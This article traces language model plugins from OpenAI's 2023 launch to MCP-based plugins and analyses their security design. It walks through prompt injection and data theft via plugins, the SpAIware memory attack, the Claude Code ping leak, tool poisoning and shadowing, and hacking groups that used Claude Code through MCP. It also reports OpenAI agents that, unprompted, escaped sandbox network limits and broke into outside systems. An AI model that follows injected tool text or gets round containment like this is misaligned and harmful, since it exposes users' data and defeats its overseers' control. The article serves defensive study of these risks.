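# Safety Design of Language Model Plugins

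## What language model plugins are and where they came from

A language model plugin is a package that lets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, use an outside tool or service, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a shop's ordering service. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, introduced plugins in March 2023, withdrew them about a year later, and brought the name back in 2026 for a larger kind of package that can also hold written instructions for the model. Its competitors Anthropic and Google offer similar packages. Plugins raise safety questions because a model with plugins can send an email or place an order, and because it reads text that strangers wrote.

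On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Its information comes from training data, which ends at some date and leaves out nearly everything private. It also cannot act on what it writes. Its output may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process", as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) put it when announcing the first plugins.

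Someone planning a dinner might ask a language model whether a restaurant is open tonight. The model alone can rely only on its training text, which may be a year or two old, so it needs a browser to check. If they ask what the dinner will cost after tax, a service charge and an uneven split among eleven people, the model may make a mistake, whereas a few lines of code give the same exact figure every time. If they ask for a table, the model can write a polite request, but it needs access to the restaurant's own system to make the booking.

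A program uses another program's services through an API (application programming interface), a fixed list of requests that the service will accept. The weather app on a phone uses one to fetch the forecast. A plugin lets a language model use an API. The model cannot send requests itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare*, a news report on the 2023 launch, describes a user asking where to spend a few nights in Paris. The model calls a hotel plugin, receives the hotel data, and turns it into an ordinary answer.

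The software that carries the request is part of the platform, the product that runs the model (here, ChatGPT). The plugin layer is everything the platform puts between the model and the outside world, such as permissions, confirmations and logs. If this layer blocks a tool call, the call is not carried out, whatever the model wrote.

### The launch in March 2023

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, describing them as "tools designed specifically for language models with safety as a core principle". Twelve outside companies had built the first ones, including Expedia and KAYAK (travel), OpenTable (restaurants), Instacart (groceries), Klarna and Shopify (other shopping), Slack (workplace messages) and Wolfram (mathematics). Zapier connects other applications, so its single plugin reached Gmail, Google Sheets and many more. The other three plugins came from FiscalNote, Milo and Speak.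 OpenAI credited several earlier research systems that had given models access to the web, including its own WebGPT.

OpenAI ran two further plugins itself. One was a web browser that could read pages but not submit forms. The other, the code interpreter, let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, a closed environment whose programs cannot reach outside files, networks or accounts without permission. Ordinary web browsers similarly isolate the pages they open, so a script on a recipe site cannot look through the photographs on the reader's laptop.

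For private documents, OpenAI instead published the code of a retrieval plugin and left developers to run their own copies. The plugin searches a collection of files, notes or emails and adds the best-matching passages to the conversation. It finds them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer stores the embeddings in a database, and when a user asks a question, the plugin looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An employee who asks how much holiday carries over into January can get the right paragraph of the staff handbook, even if the handbook only uses the term "annual leave".

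Because this plugin only reads, OpenAI reasoned that it had no external effects and that "the main risk is data authorization and privacy". Developers were to load only documents they had the right to use and could share in users' conversations. This seems a fair account of the risks of a retrieval plugin running alone, but a less complete one when the same conversation includes a plugin that can send information, since a mailbox holds text from anyone who writes to it.

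The danger there is prompt injection, in which someone places text in content a model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. Suppose a person asks for a summary of a recipe page, and a line below the ingredients contains an instruction to find the person's latest email and forward it. The model receives both the request and the page as text, and it may follow the inserted instruction as well as the request.

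Before the launch, OpenAI's red-teamers, testers who attack a product to find its weaknesses, had discovered ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI gave these findings as a reason for releasing plugins slowly, to a small group from a waitlist. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, later reported on a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, the first working one against ChatGPT plugins that Willison had seen. ChatGPT used a plugin called WebPilot to fetch a web page, and a prompt injection on that page led to the theft of the user's private email.

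### Actions, apps, and plugins again

OpenAI began offering plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers as a beta feature on 12 May 2023, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, and the code interpreter followed on 6 July. In June Willison was using OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter daily, but he had not kept using any third-party plugin. He quoted Matt Rickard's view that chat suits plugins badly because people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. None of the three mentioned security in these remarks. These are only a few opinions, without usage figures to support them, but they suggest that the problem was weak demand.

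On 6 November 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) presented the replacement for plugins, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. Anyone could set one up with their own instructions and reference files, without writing code. A GPT could also have Actions, which connect it to outside APIs as plugins had done. Developers could define an Action by reusing a plugin's manifest, the file that names the plugin and describes it to the model. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, set 19 March 2024, just under a year after plugins launched, as the day when users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them. Existing conversations could continue until 9 April.

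An Action consists of a schema, which lists the requests the outside service accepts, and a way of signing in. Some services need no sign-in, and some take a secret key from the developer. When each user has their own account, OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* prescribes OAuth, a widely used sign-in method. OAuth uses a token, a revocable credential that lets one service act for a user on another, within a list of permissions called its scope. For example, when a photo-printing site needs access to a user's online albums, the user typically signs in with the company that stores them and agrees to the request. The site then gets a token that gives it access to the albums but not the user's email, without receiving the user's password.

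In 2023 OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to models. Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later created one called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for how programs offer their tools to models. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. A calendar company can write one MCP server for use with ChatGPT, Claude and any other product that follows the standard, much as a keyboard maker can build one USB plug for everybody's computer.

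On 6 October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) presented a new generation of ChatGPT apps built on this standard. Maginative's *ChatGPT Turns into a Platform* described OpenAI's use of a competitor's protocol as a rare case of industry convergence. The new apps could show maps, playlists and other interactive elements inside the conversation. Expedia was again among the first partners, alongside Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. In December, OpenAI opened a directory of apps and began accepting submissions from developers for review (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

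OpenAI began using the word "plugin" again on 26 March 2026, when it added plugins to Codex, its programming agent (a model that works through many steps on its own). These plugins bundled connections to outside services with written instructions, and at launch they were available only in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. Ars Technica's *With new plugins feature, OpenAI officially takes Codex beyond coding* (2026) described the move as an apparent attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models, which both had similar features. Anthropic had released its version about five months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026), and had also released more than a dozen ready-made plugins, for fields such as marketing and finance, for Claude Cowork, its tool for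 work beyond programming.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's app directory with a plugin directory and left existing app connections unchanged. It is also retiring custom GPTs. *GPTs in ChatGPT* sets the standard retirement date for affected customers on the Enterprise plan as 11 December 2026. The date is 11 February 2027 for those with an approved deferral and for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Instructions and reference files may transfer to a plugin. Actions do not transfer automatically, so a developer who turned a 2023 plugin into an Action now has to build and test a replacement.

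### What a plugin contains now

The current terms are easy to confuse, partly because "plugin" in 2023 meant roughly what "app" means now. An app connects ChatGPT to one outside service, such as Slack or Google Drive, so that the model can read information or take actions there. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model loads to carry out a kind of task, and it may not involve an outside service. A plugin is now an installable package that can contain skills, apps or both.

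OpenAI's current help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a plugin called Project Updates, which collects a team's progress from Slack and Linear, a project-tracking service, and drafts a weekly report. The plugin's links to Slack and Linear are apps, and its instructions for laying out the report according to the team's template are a skill. If an administrator switches off the Slack app, the plugin can no longer read messages there, but the skill may still work with text the user pastes in.

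Plugins can also include app templates, which are connections that an administrator must configure before anyone can use them, and extensions, which add things like forms, settings and interactive views. On disk, a plugin is a folder containing a manifest named plugin.json, a directory of skills if there are any, and a file listing the bundled MCP servers. According to Neowin, OpenAI advises developers to write a skill while they are still experimenting or for a personal workflow, and to package a plugin once several teams or projects need the same thing.

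Installing a plugin and giving it access to an account are separate steps. A user who installs a plugin may still have to sign in to the service, and the plugin can access only what that connection allows. According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, the documentation for Codex, uninstalling a plugin deletes the bundle but leaves its apps installed until the user changes this in ChatGPT, so removing the Gmail plugin from Codex does not disconnect Gmail.

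The larger change since 2023 is in what triggers a plugin. Users of the first plugins chose which ones to enable when they started a conversation, and OpenAI described actions as following from "a user's explicit request". ChatGPT now uses installed plugins automatically whenever they seem relevant. Some plugins also support events, so a new message or an edited document can start a task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns incoming Slack and Microsoft Teams messages into updated documents while the user is away. The text that starts a task may therefore come from someone other than the user and arrive when nobody is watching.

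## Why safety was placed in the plugin layer

OpenAI argues that plugins can serve as a safety measure because the model only writes a tool call, and the software platform around it decides what to do with that call. The platform's safeguards therefore don't require the model to have understood the request correctly. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to email the minutes of a meeting to one colleague, and the model writes a call that would send them to the whole company. The platform can refuse the call or allow only addresses that the user has mentioned. It can also show the user the list of recipients and wait for approval, and keep a record so that someone can later find out what happened.

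Developers also train models to write fewer bad calls, but training doesn't guarantee that the next call will be a good one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the rules outside it. If the software enforces the list of permitted actions properly, an administrator can shorten the list without allowing anything that was previously blocked, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

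Keeping the check outside the model matters. Some safeguards are instructions in the model's context, the text it works from. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, rejects this approach because a single successful prompt injection can both defeat the check and trigger the forbidden action. A second model used as the guard can also fail. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a guard which denies 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can usually try more than once.

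### A few described channels

OpenAI applied this reasoning most strictly to the code interpreter. A short program can send anything to any address on the internet, so in 2023 OpenAI blocked all internet access from the sandbox where the interpreter ran code. OpenAI admitted that this limited what the interpreter could do but considered it "the right initial tradeoff". It offered third-party plugins for outside access, calling them "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world".

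A model with open network access could buy a train ticket by writing a program that visits the railway's website and fills in the forms, but a bad program could send the passenger's card details to the wrong place. A railway plugin might offer only three requests: search for trains, hold a seat and buy a ticket. Each has a fixed set of fields and goes to one company's server. It is much easier for the platform to attach a rule to "buy a ticket", such as always asking the user first, than to write rules for every program a model might produce.

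OpenAI later relaxed the trade-off. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that can run code with limited network access and also connect to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI's second argument for plugins was accuracy. Language models sometimes invent facts, which is called hallucination. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model behind ChatGPT at the time, warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who have seen a model get familiar subjects right begin to trust it on unfamiliar ones. A plugin can replace a guess with a current web page or a computed total, and OpenAI expected that references to sources would let users check the answer.

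This argument seems stronger for arithmetic than for citing sources. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT* recalled OpenAI's own research on WebGPT, its experimental web-reading system from 2021, which had quoted unreliable sources and cherry-picked material from sites that users were likely to find convincing, even where better sources existed. Users may also feel reassured by a reference without opening it. There is some tension between the two arguments, because every page a plugin fetches to correct the model's memory contains text written by a stranger, which creates another opportunity for prompt injection.

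### The older principles

Computer scientists worked out most of the reasoning for a mediating layer long before language models existed. Three principles from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", apply directly to plugins.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every request and nothing can bypass the check. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage if the program goes wrong or someone hijacks it. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses a request unless a rule allows it. This default makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets an entry on a list of permitted actions, a user soon complains that something doesn't work, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

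The 2023 plugins followed these principles fairly closely. ChatGPT carried the requests to plugins itself, most plugins reached a single company's service, and the model could not call a plugin until the user had enabled it. There is some historical reason for caution about the first of these, complete mediation. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that it had "failed to thrive", whereas least privilege had become a staple of security practice.

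Researchers have since built both ideas into protections for AI agents, often without naming them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) gives several examples. One design puts firewalls around an agent's inputs, its data and its sequence of actions, which amounts to complete mediation. Another, called Progent, gives developers a language for specifying what an agent may do.

ChatGPT arguably applies least privilege less strictly than it used to, because users no longer choose their plugins for each conversation. A payments plugin added last month may still be available to the model while it summarises a recipe. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool a model can see as authority the model holds the whole time, and recommends exposing risky tools only when a task calls for them.

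### What the argument depends on

For a plugin layer to keep its users safe, at least four things need to be true:

1. Every effect on the outside world passes through the layer.
2. The layer can tell a call that the user wants from one that the user does not want.
3. Text written by outsiders does not decide which calls the model makes.
4. Plugins that are safe separately remain safe together.

**Every effect passes through the layer.** Some effects are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the SpAIware attack, in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, the Mac app sent the user's conversations to the attacker, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. Loading an image contacts an outside server, just as a tool call does, even though it looks like part of displaying an answer.

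OpenAI had a much larger failure of this kind during internal training and evaluation. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards and was running agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. The agents could still use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could be made to send requests to the internet for them. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used it to get past the network restrictions and communicate between sandboxes. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

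*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to poor implementation and denies that it shows containment is hopeless. The package service let the agents bypass the check, and a better design would have prevented that. This seems right about the package service, but a platform with many plugins has many shared services, and the agents needed only one to get around the check.

Safety in the plugin layer also requires the layer to tell wanted calls from unwanted ones. This condition is harder to meet because the layer receives the call but not the reason for it. A call that emails last year's tax return to an accountant looks the same whether the user requested it or instructions on a web page triggered it.

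Phone permissions are mostly settled when someone installs an app, because the app does a fairly fixed job, but a model's job changes with every message. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, to say that they have finished. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. Someone or something has to work out new permissions from each casually worded request, and by then the conversation may already contain text from strangers.

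Even a sensible rule can apply at the wrong level of detail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. A prompt injection hidden in a code file exploited this exemption to leak secrets through the address lookup that ping triggers. The exemption was based on the command's name, although the danger came from the address.

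*AgentKernel* proposes that the checkpoint consider what the agent intends and why, with firmer limits underneath on what its programs can do. However, judging intent takes something like another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool. A check that considers the reason for a call is therefore better informed but less predictable than one that doesn't. Claude Code now combines the two, using a model to assess each action alongside fixed permission rules.

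By default, text written by outsiders can determine which plugin calls a model makes, because nothing in the text the model receives reliably marks which words have authority. Training helps, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways past it.

A rule that the model must never follow outside text would not work either, because a tool's documentation is outside text and the model has to follow it to use the tool. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may read that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that this differs from a prompt injection in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Web browsers have a comparable problem with scripts that a page loads from other sites, so they check each script's origin and limit what it can do. Current agents have no dependable way to do either.

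Plugins that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The email theft described earlier took two plugins. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* reports that Zapier fetched the email and a second WebPilot request then sent the contents out. Each plugin did what its maker had built it to do, so checking plugins one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

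*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* provides some rough evidence about which of these conditions fail most often. It sorts eleven real attacks on AI agents by the security principles each one violated. Only three involved a failure of complete mediation, but in all eleven information flowed somewhere it should not have. The researchers picked these cases as representative, not at random, but the pattern suggests that attackers more often misuse a permitted channel than find a way around the check.

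### Where the harm comes from

The attackers so far have mostly been outsiders who write something that the model reads. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that used a web browser on a user's behalf, sorted risks by whether the website, the user or the model might be "misaligned". With plugins, the plugin's developer might be misaligned too.

A plugin's maker writes the description that the model relies on and receives whatever data the model puts into a call. A careless maker may leave security holes or request more information than the plugin needs. A dishonest one could write a description that leads the model to make calls the user never wanted. The platform can limit the data it hands over, but it has little control over that data once it reaches someone else's server.

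The model can also cause harm without anyone intending it. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI tested it on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused at least some nuisance. Eight could easily be reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. These figures come from an early-2025 model without its safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often current products go wrong. Permissions don't prevent errors like the misdirected email, because permission to send email also lets the model send it to the wrong person.

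Models may also pursue aims their developers did not intend, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did while working on evaluation tasks. The plugin layer has an advantage here because a rule that blocks files from leaving a company works the same way whether the call came from a planted instruction or from the model's own mistaken plan.

### Users who intend harm

Many of the plugin layer's safeguards exist to carry out the user's wishes, so they don't stop a malicious user. A fraudster, for example, will grant every permission and approve every confirmation.

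OpenAI knew about this problem in 2023, partly from its red-teamers' findings on spam and fraud. It acknowledged that plugins might increase the capabilities of people who would "defraud, mislead, or abuse others". A chatbot could already write a scam email, and with a mail plugin it could also send that email to everyone on a list.

The GPT-4 System Card reported an experiment on how tools change a model's abilities. A red-teamer connected GPT-4 to several tools for chemistry research and purchasing, and the combination completed a multi-step task, from searching the literature to finding a supplier. The test started from a harmless medicine, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same approach for a dangerous purpose. It concluded that developers should test powerful models together with the tools and people around them, because testing the model alone can miss such risks.

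By 2025 people were misusing connected tools in practice. One of Anthropic's (2025) case studies describes a criminal who used MCP to analyse stolen data and build profiles of the victims. A few months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a far more ambitious operation by a group that the company judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

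The group connected Claude Code to hacking tools through MCP servers. Its software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve major steps. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work.

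A security firm testing a client's network and a spy breaking into one can make identical calls, so inspecting each call separately would not have distinguished them. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. For this kind of misuse, logs that cover many calls over time seem more useful than permissions. The operators also controlled the tools at the other end, so they had no reason to restrict those tools.

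Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, suggests that this way of working has spread. One group, whose methods Anthropic considered consistent with Russian state espionage, automated so much that its human operator stepped in mainly to edit the skills that guided Claude Code. Another group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates, used a tool server to connect the model to reverse-engineering software and searched programs for security flaws. Anthropic selected these cases for being notable, and they involve only its own models, so they are not evidence of how common such misuse is, but they do indicate that it no longer takes a large team of experts.

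Some attackers have also disguised their activity in the logs by using stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers to an AI company. The activity then appears to come from the keys' rightful owners. An activist who targeted European political parties worked this way for a month.

Stopping malicious users therefore depends in large part on the model's own refusals and on monitoring by the company that runs it. In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97% of requests involving illicit activities. This caution also led to more needless refusals. On a standard set of tests that includes checks for them, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the ordinary chat model OpenAI built it on.

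### Safer than what?

At the launch, some critics thought the whole approach was mistaken because a chatbot without plugins cannot send spam or read anyone's mailbox. In their view, plugins create a danger that safeguards in the plugin layer only partly remove. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert who had been on OpenAI's red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

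Analytics India Magazine's *ChatGPT Plugins, Next Big Disaster in the Making* argued that the first plugins looked safe because OpenAI had carefully chosen them and limited who could use them. It argued that neither precaution would last once outside developers could build plugins for everyone, and that a gradual release would only delay the problem. The magazine also doubted that OpenAI could be trusted to regulate itself. It was at least right that the delay would be short, since all ChatGPT Plus subscribers had access about seven weeks after the announcement.

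A chatbot with plugins can do more damage than one without them, and OpenAI did not deny this. The best defense of plugins is to compare them with what developers might build on their own, rather than with a chatbot that has no tools. Users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI noted that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. A developer might give a model the password to a mailbox and write a script that runs whatever the model proposes. That setup has the same dangers as a mail plugin without its checks, so a plugin layer that catches some bad calls is an improvement.

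How well this reply works depends on the user. Programmers and criminals can connect models to tools themselves. Anthropic mentions PentAGI, one of several publicly available frameworks that reproduce much of the set-up from the 2025 espionage campaign. For these people, unmediated access is a realistic alternative to plugins. But most ChatGPT users in 2023 would never have written a script to connect a model to their email. Without plugins, they would have had a chatbot that could only produce text, so for them the layer has to be safe enough to justify risks they would not otherwise have taken.

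## How a plugin describes itself to the model and gets called

The platform puts the developer's description of a plugin into the model's context, and the model uses it to decide when to call the plugin and what to send. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour by rewording the description, and some were doing so within three months of the 2023 launch.

### One flight search in 2023

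Suppose that in June 2023 someone enabled the plugin from KAYAK, the travel search site, and asked ChatGPT for flights from Boston to Lisbon. Two files described for the platform what the plugin could do. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces simplified versions of both.

The manifest gives the plugin's name, its sign-in method, some contact details and the address of a second file, the API specification. It also holds two descriptions of the plugin, one for people browsing the plugin store and one for the model. KAYAK used the same sentence for both, beginning "Search flights, stays & rental cars". The API specification lists the requests that KAYAK's server accepts. One request, searchFlights, has the summary "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates". Each request has fields to fill in, such as the flight's origin, and each field has its own short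 description.

When the user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the description written for the model and the list of requests to the conversation, so KAYAK's text reached the model before the user had typed anything. OpenAI's documentation called this a message "invisible to end users", according to a developer who quoted it in the OpenAI forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*

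The user then asked about flights. The model compared the request with the descriptions of the enabled plugins and picked KAYAK. It chose searchFlights from the summary and wrote a tool call with Boston as the origin. The model also relies on the developer's field descriptions to decide what to send. KAYAK's description of the origin field included the note "Will be approximated if not specified", so a model without the user's location could leave the field blank and let KAYAK approximate it.

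The platform sent the call to KAYAK's server, sometimes with details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The server ran the search and returned the results. These went into the model's context as text, which gave the developer's words another way to reach the model. The model then used the results to write an answer for the user.

In 2023, OpenAI's policy barred developers from putting instructions for ChatGPT in these replies. Iqbal and colleagues found several plugins that did so anyway. One of them, AI Agents, included a field named "instructions" with directions for interpreting the rest of the reply. Those directions were probably harmless, but nothing in the path of the call prevented a plugin from sending harmful ones.

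### What an MCP server changes

A travel company building a plugin today would probably offer its flight search through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The platform requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and a schema defining the fields a call may contain. When the model picks a tool, the platform sends the server the tool's name and the values for the fields. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers this exchange, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use them automatically.

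The developer's text still reaches the model through the descriptions, the schema and the results. It can also reach the model through error messages, which the standard recommends passing on so that the model can correct itself. For example, if the model requests a flight for last Tuesday, the server can reply that the departure date must be in the future. But error messages also give the developer another way to tell the model what to do next.

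A platform can't simply stop a plugin's replies from affecting later calls, because some tools depend on this. In one of the standard's examples, a shop's server creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its next call to add an item.

An MCP server's list of tools can also change while people are using it. The server can notify the platform, which then fetches the new list and its descriptions. By contrast, OpenAI's stated policy in 2023 was to remove plugins that changed. The July 2026 version of the MCP standard limits such changes a little: the list must not depend on the connection or on what the user did earlier. It may still depend on the user's permissions, and a dishonest operator's server can ignore the rule. According to an announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the same version ended the opening handshake and the sessions that linked requests,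 so each request now carries its own information about the software that sent it.

Tool names can also cause confusion when a conversation uses several servers. A name has to be unique only within its own server, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search". The standard recommends adding something to the tool's name to identify the server, but warns against relying on the server's own name, because another server may have the same one.

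The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification advises platforms to treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Platforms still can't ignore untrusted descriptions, because the model needs a description to use the tool.

### What 268 plugins could have done

Iqbal and colleagues examined how much harm the 2023 plugins could do with this access. They started with attacks that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that could also apply to ChatGPT plugins. They added new attacks by considering what users, plugins and the platform could each do to the others. The resulting list covers risks between plugins and users, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another.

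They compared the list with 268 plugins available in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, plus a few from later dates. For each one they downloaded the manifest, the API specification and the privacy policy. They read the manifests and specifications by hand, noting what the plugin did, whether it needed an account and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the suspicious function. They revised the list as they learned more and finished on 31 July.

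The table gives the number of plugins that showed each capability. A dash marks a risk that the researchers considered possible but for which they counted no plugins.

| Parties | Risk | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | A plugin takes over the user's computer | 2 |
| | A plugin takes over the user's account on another service | 27 |
| | A plugin harvests the user's data | 35 |
| | A plugin favours its partners | – |
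| | A plugin manipulates the user | 37 |
| | A plugin refuses to serve the user | 2 |
| | Users overload a plugin | 1 |
| Plugins and the platform | A plugin takes over the model or the conversation | 6 |
| | The platform diverts or invents a plugin's answers | 1 |
| | The platform steals a plugin's data | – |
| | A plugin pollutes the model's training data | 1 |
| | A plugin refuses to serve the platform | – |
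| | The platform overloads a plugin | – |
| Plugins and other plugins | A plugin takes requests meant for another | 12 |
| | A plugin takes all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | A plugin influences what another receives | 2 |

These numbers measure what the plugins could have done, not what they did. ChatSSHPlug, for example, helped people manage remote computers and asked for their password or private key. Its developer may have been honest, but anyone who controlled the plugin, including a hacker who broke into it, could have taken over those computers. Some of the other risks may have come from bugs or careless wording. A plugin may appear in several rows, so adding up the counts would not give the number of risky plugins.

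The study could also have missed problems. The researchers could read what a plugin requested but not the software on its developer's server, so they could not tell what happened to data after it arrived there. They did not attack anyone, and they decided against submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review process because it might have accidentally harmed real users.

### Descriptions that steered the model

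AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, contained an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question. When the researchers enabled AMZPRO and wrote in Urdu, ChatGPT replied in English without calling the plugin, and it continued to use English for the rest of the session. This shows that a plugin could affect the conversation without being called. The change of language was a small nuisance, but a developer could have given the model much worse instructions in the same way.

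Expedia's description went further in promoting its plugin, telling ChatGPT to always use it "to provide travel recommendations for ANY user's travel-related queries". The researchers installed it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT sent the requests to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. The study calls this topic squatting. Because Expedia is a well-known travel company, this looks more like aggressive marketing than an attack, but a fraudulent travel agent could use the same instruction.

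A plugin's description can attract the wrong requests even if it contains no instructions to the model. Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon and had the word "Amazon" in its description. ChatGPT sent it requests that mentioned Amazon even when the user had said they did not want any third-party service. In another test, the researchers enabled plugins from Tira, an Indian beauty shop, and Jio, a separate company whose plugin also covered Tira's products. They asked specifically for Tira, but ChatGPT used Jio's plugin.

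The Tira plugin's description for users explained that it sold beauty products, but its description for the model left this out, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. The omission seems to have been an oversight. The platform let developers describe the same plugin differently to users and to the model, so a user who read only the public description could not have predicted what the model would do.

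Later tests suggest that MCP did not solve this problem. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for studying MCP's security, includes an attack that consists only of describing a tool as the best option. It worked more than 70% of the time, though the exact rate is uncertain because each attack was run only ten times. The result fits what Expedia had achieved two years earlier.

### Data the plugins received

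PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDFs, so it needed to receive the whole conversation. When the researchers tested it with a conversation that contained login credentials, ChatGPT sent those too. The plugin's privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its API specification that would have removed such information or limited what the plugin received. Users exporting a conversation may not have realised that they were also sending any passwords they had typed earlier to a third party's server.

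Users could also give information to the wrong plugin. The researchers found two plugins named Upskillr in the store with the same manifest and API specification. One was hosted at upskillr.ai, whose website matched what the plugin offered. The other was hosted at bestviewsreviews.com, and its server did not respond when they tried it. They couldn't determine whether the copy was malicious, but even a harmless duplicate could have received requests that users meant for the original.

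The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. It suggested reporting problems with the model itself, such as ignored instructions, through a separate channel, and the researchers did so. They also answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. At least one plugin developer had also told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

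OpenAI's answer is easier to defend if "the platform" means its own computers, since none of the cases above involved breaking into them. But that definition is a narrow basis for judging a product whose users had been told that safety was a core principle. In most of these cases, the person at risk was a user who trusted ChatGPT to choose the right plugin and send it only what it needed.

### Tool poisoning

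AMZPRO's instruction was open and fairly innocent, but an attacker can use the same method to steal data. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that hide malicious instructions in a tool's description. Many products showed users only a short, simplified version of the description but gave the model all of it.

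The company tested this on Cursor, a popular programming agent, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool had an extra field for a note, and its description included instructions for the model to read two private files, put their contents in the note and avoid mentioning this to the user. One file could contain passwords for other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full note, so the call looked like a request to add two numbers.

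In another experiment, the company connected Cursor to a trustworthy server with a tool for sending email and a second server with the bogus adding tool. The adding tool's description now claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor sent every email to that address, even when the user named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because one tool's description changes how the model uses another.

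Shadowing is hard to notice because the malicious tool does not have to run. The log shows a call to a trusted email tool that looks normal except for the wrong recipient.

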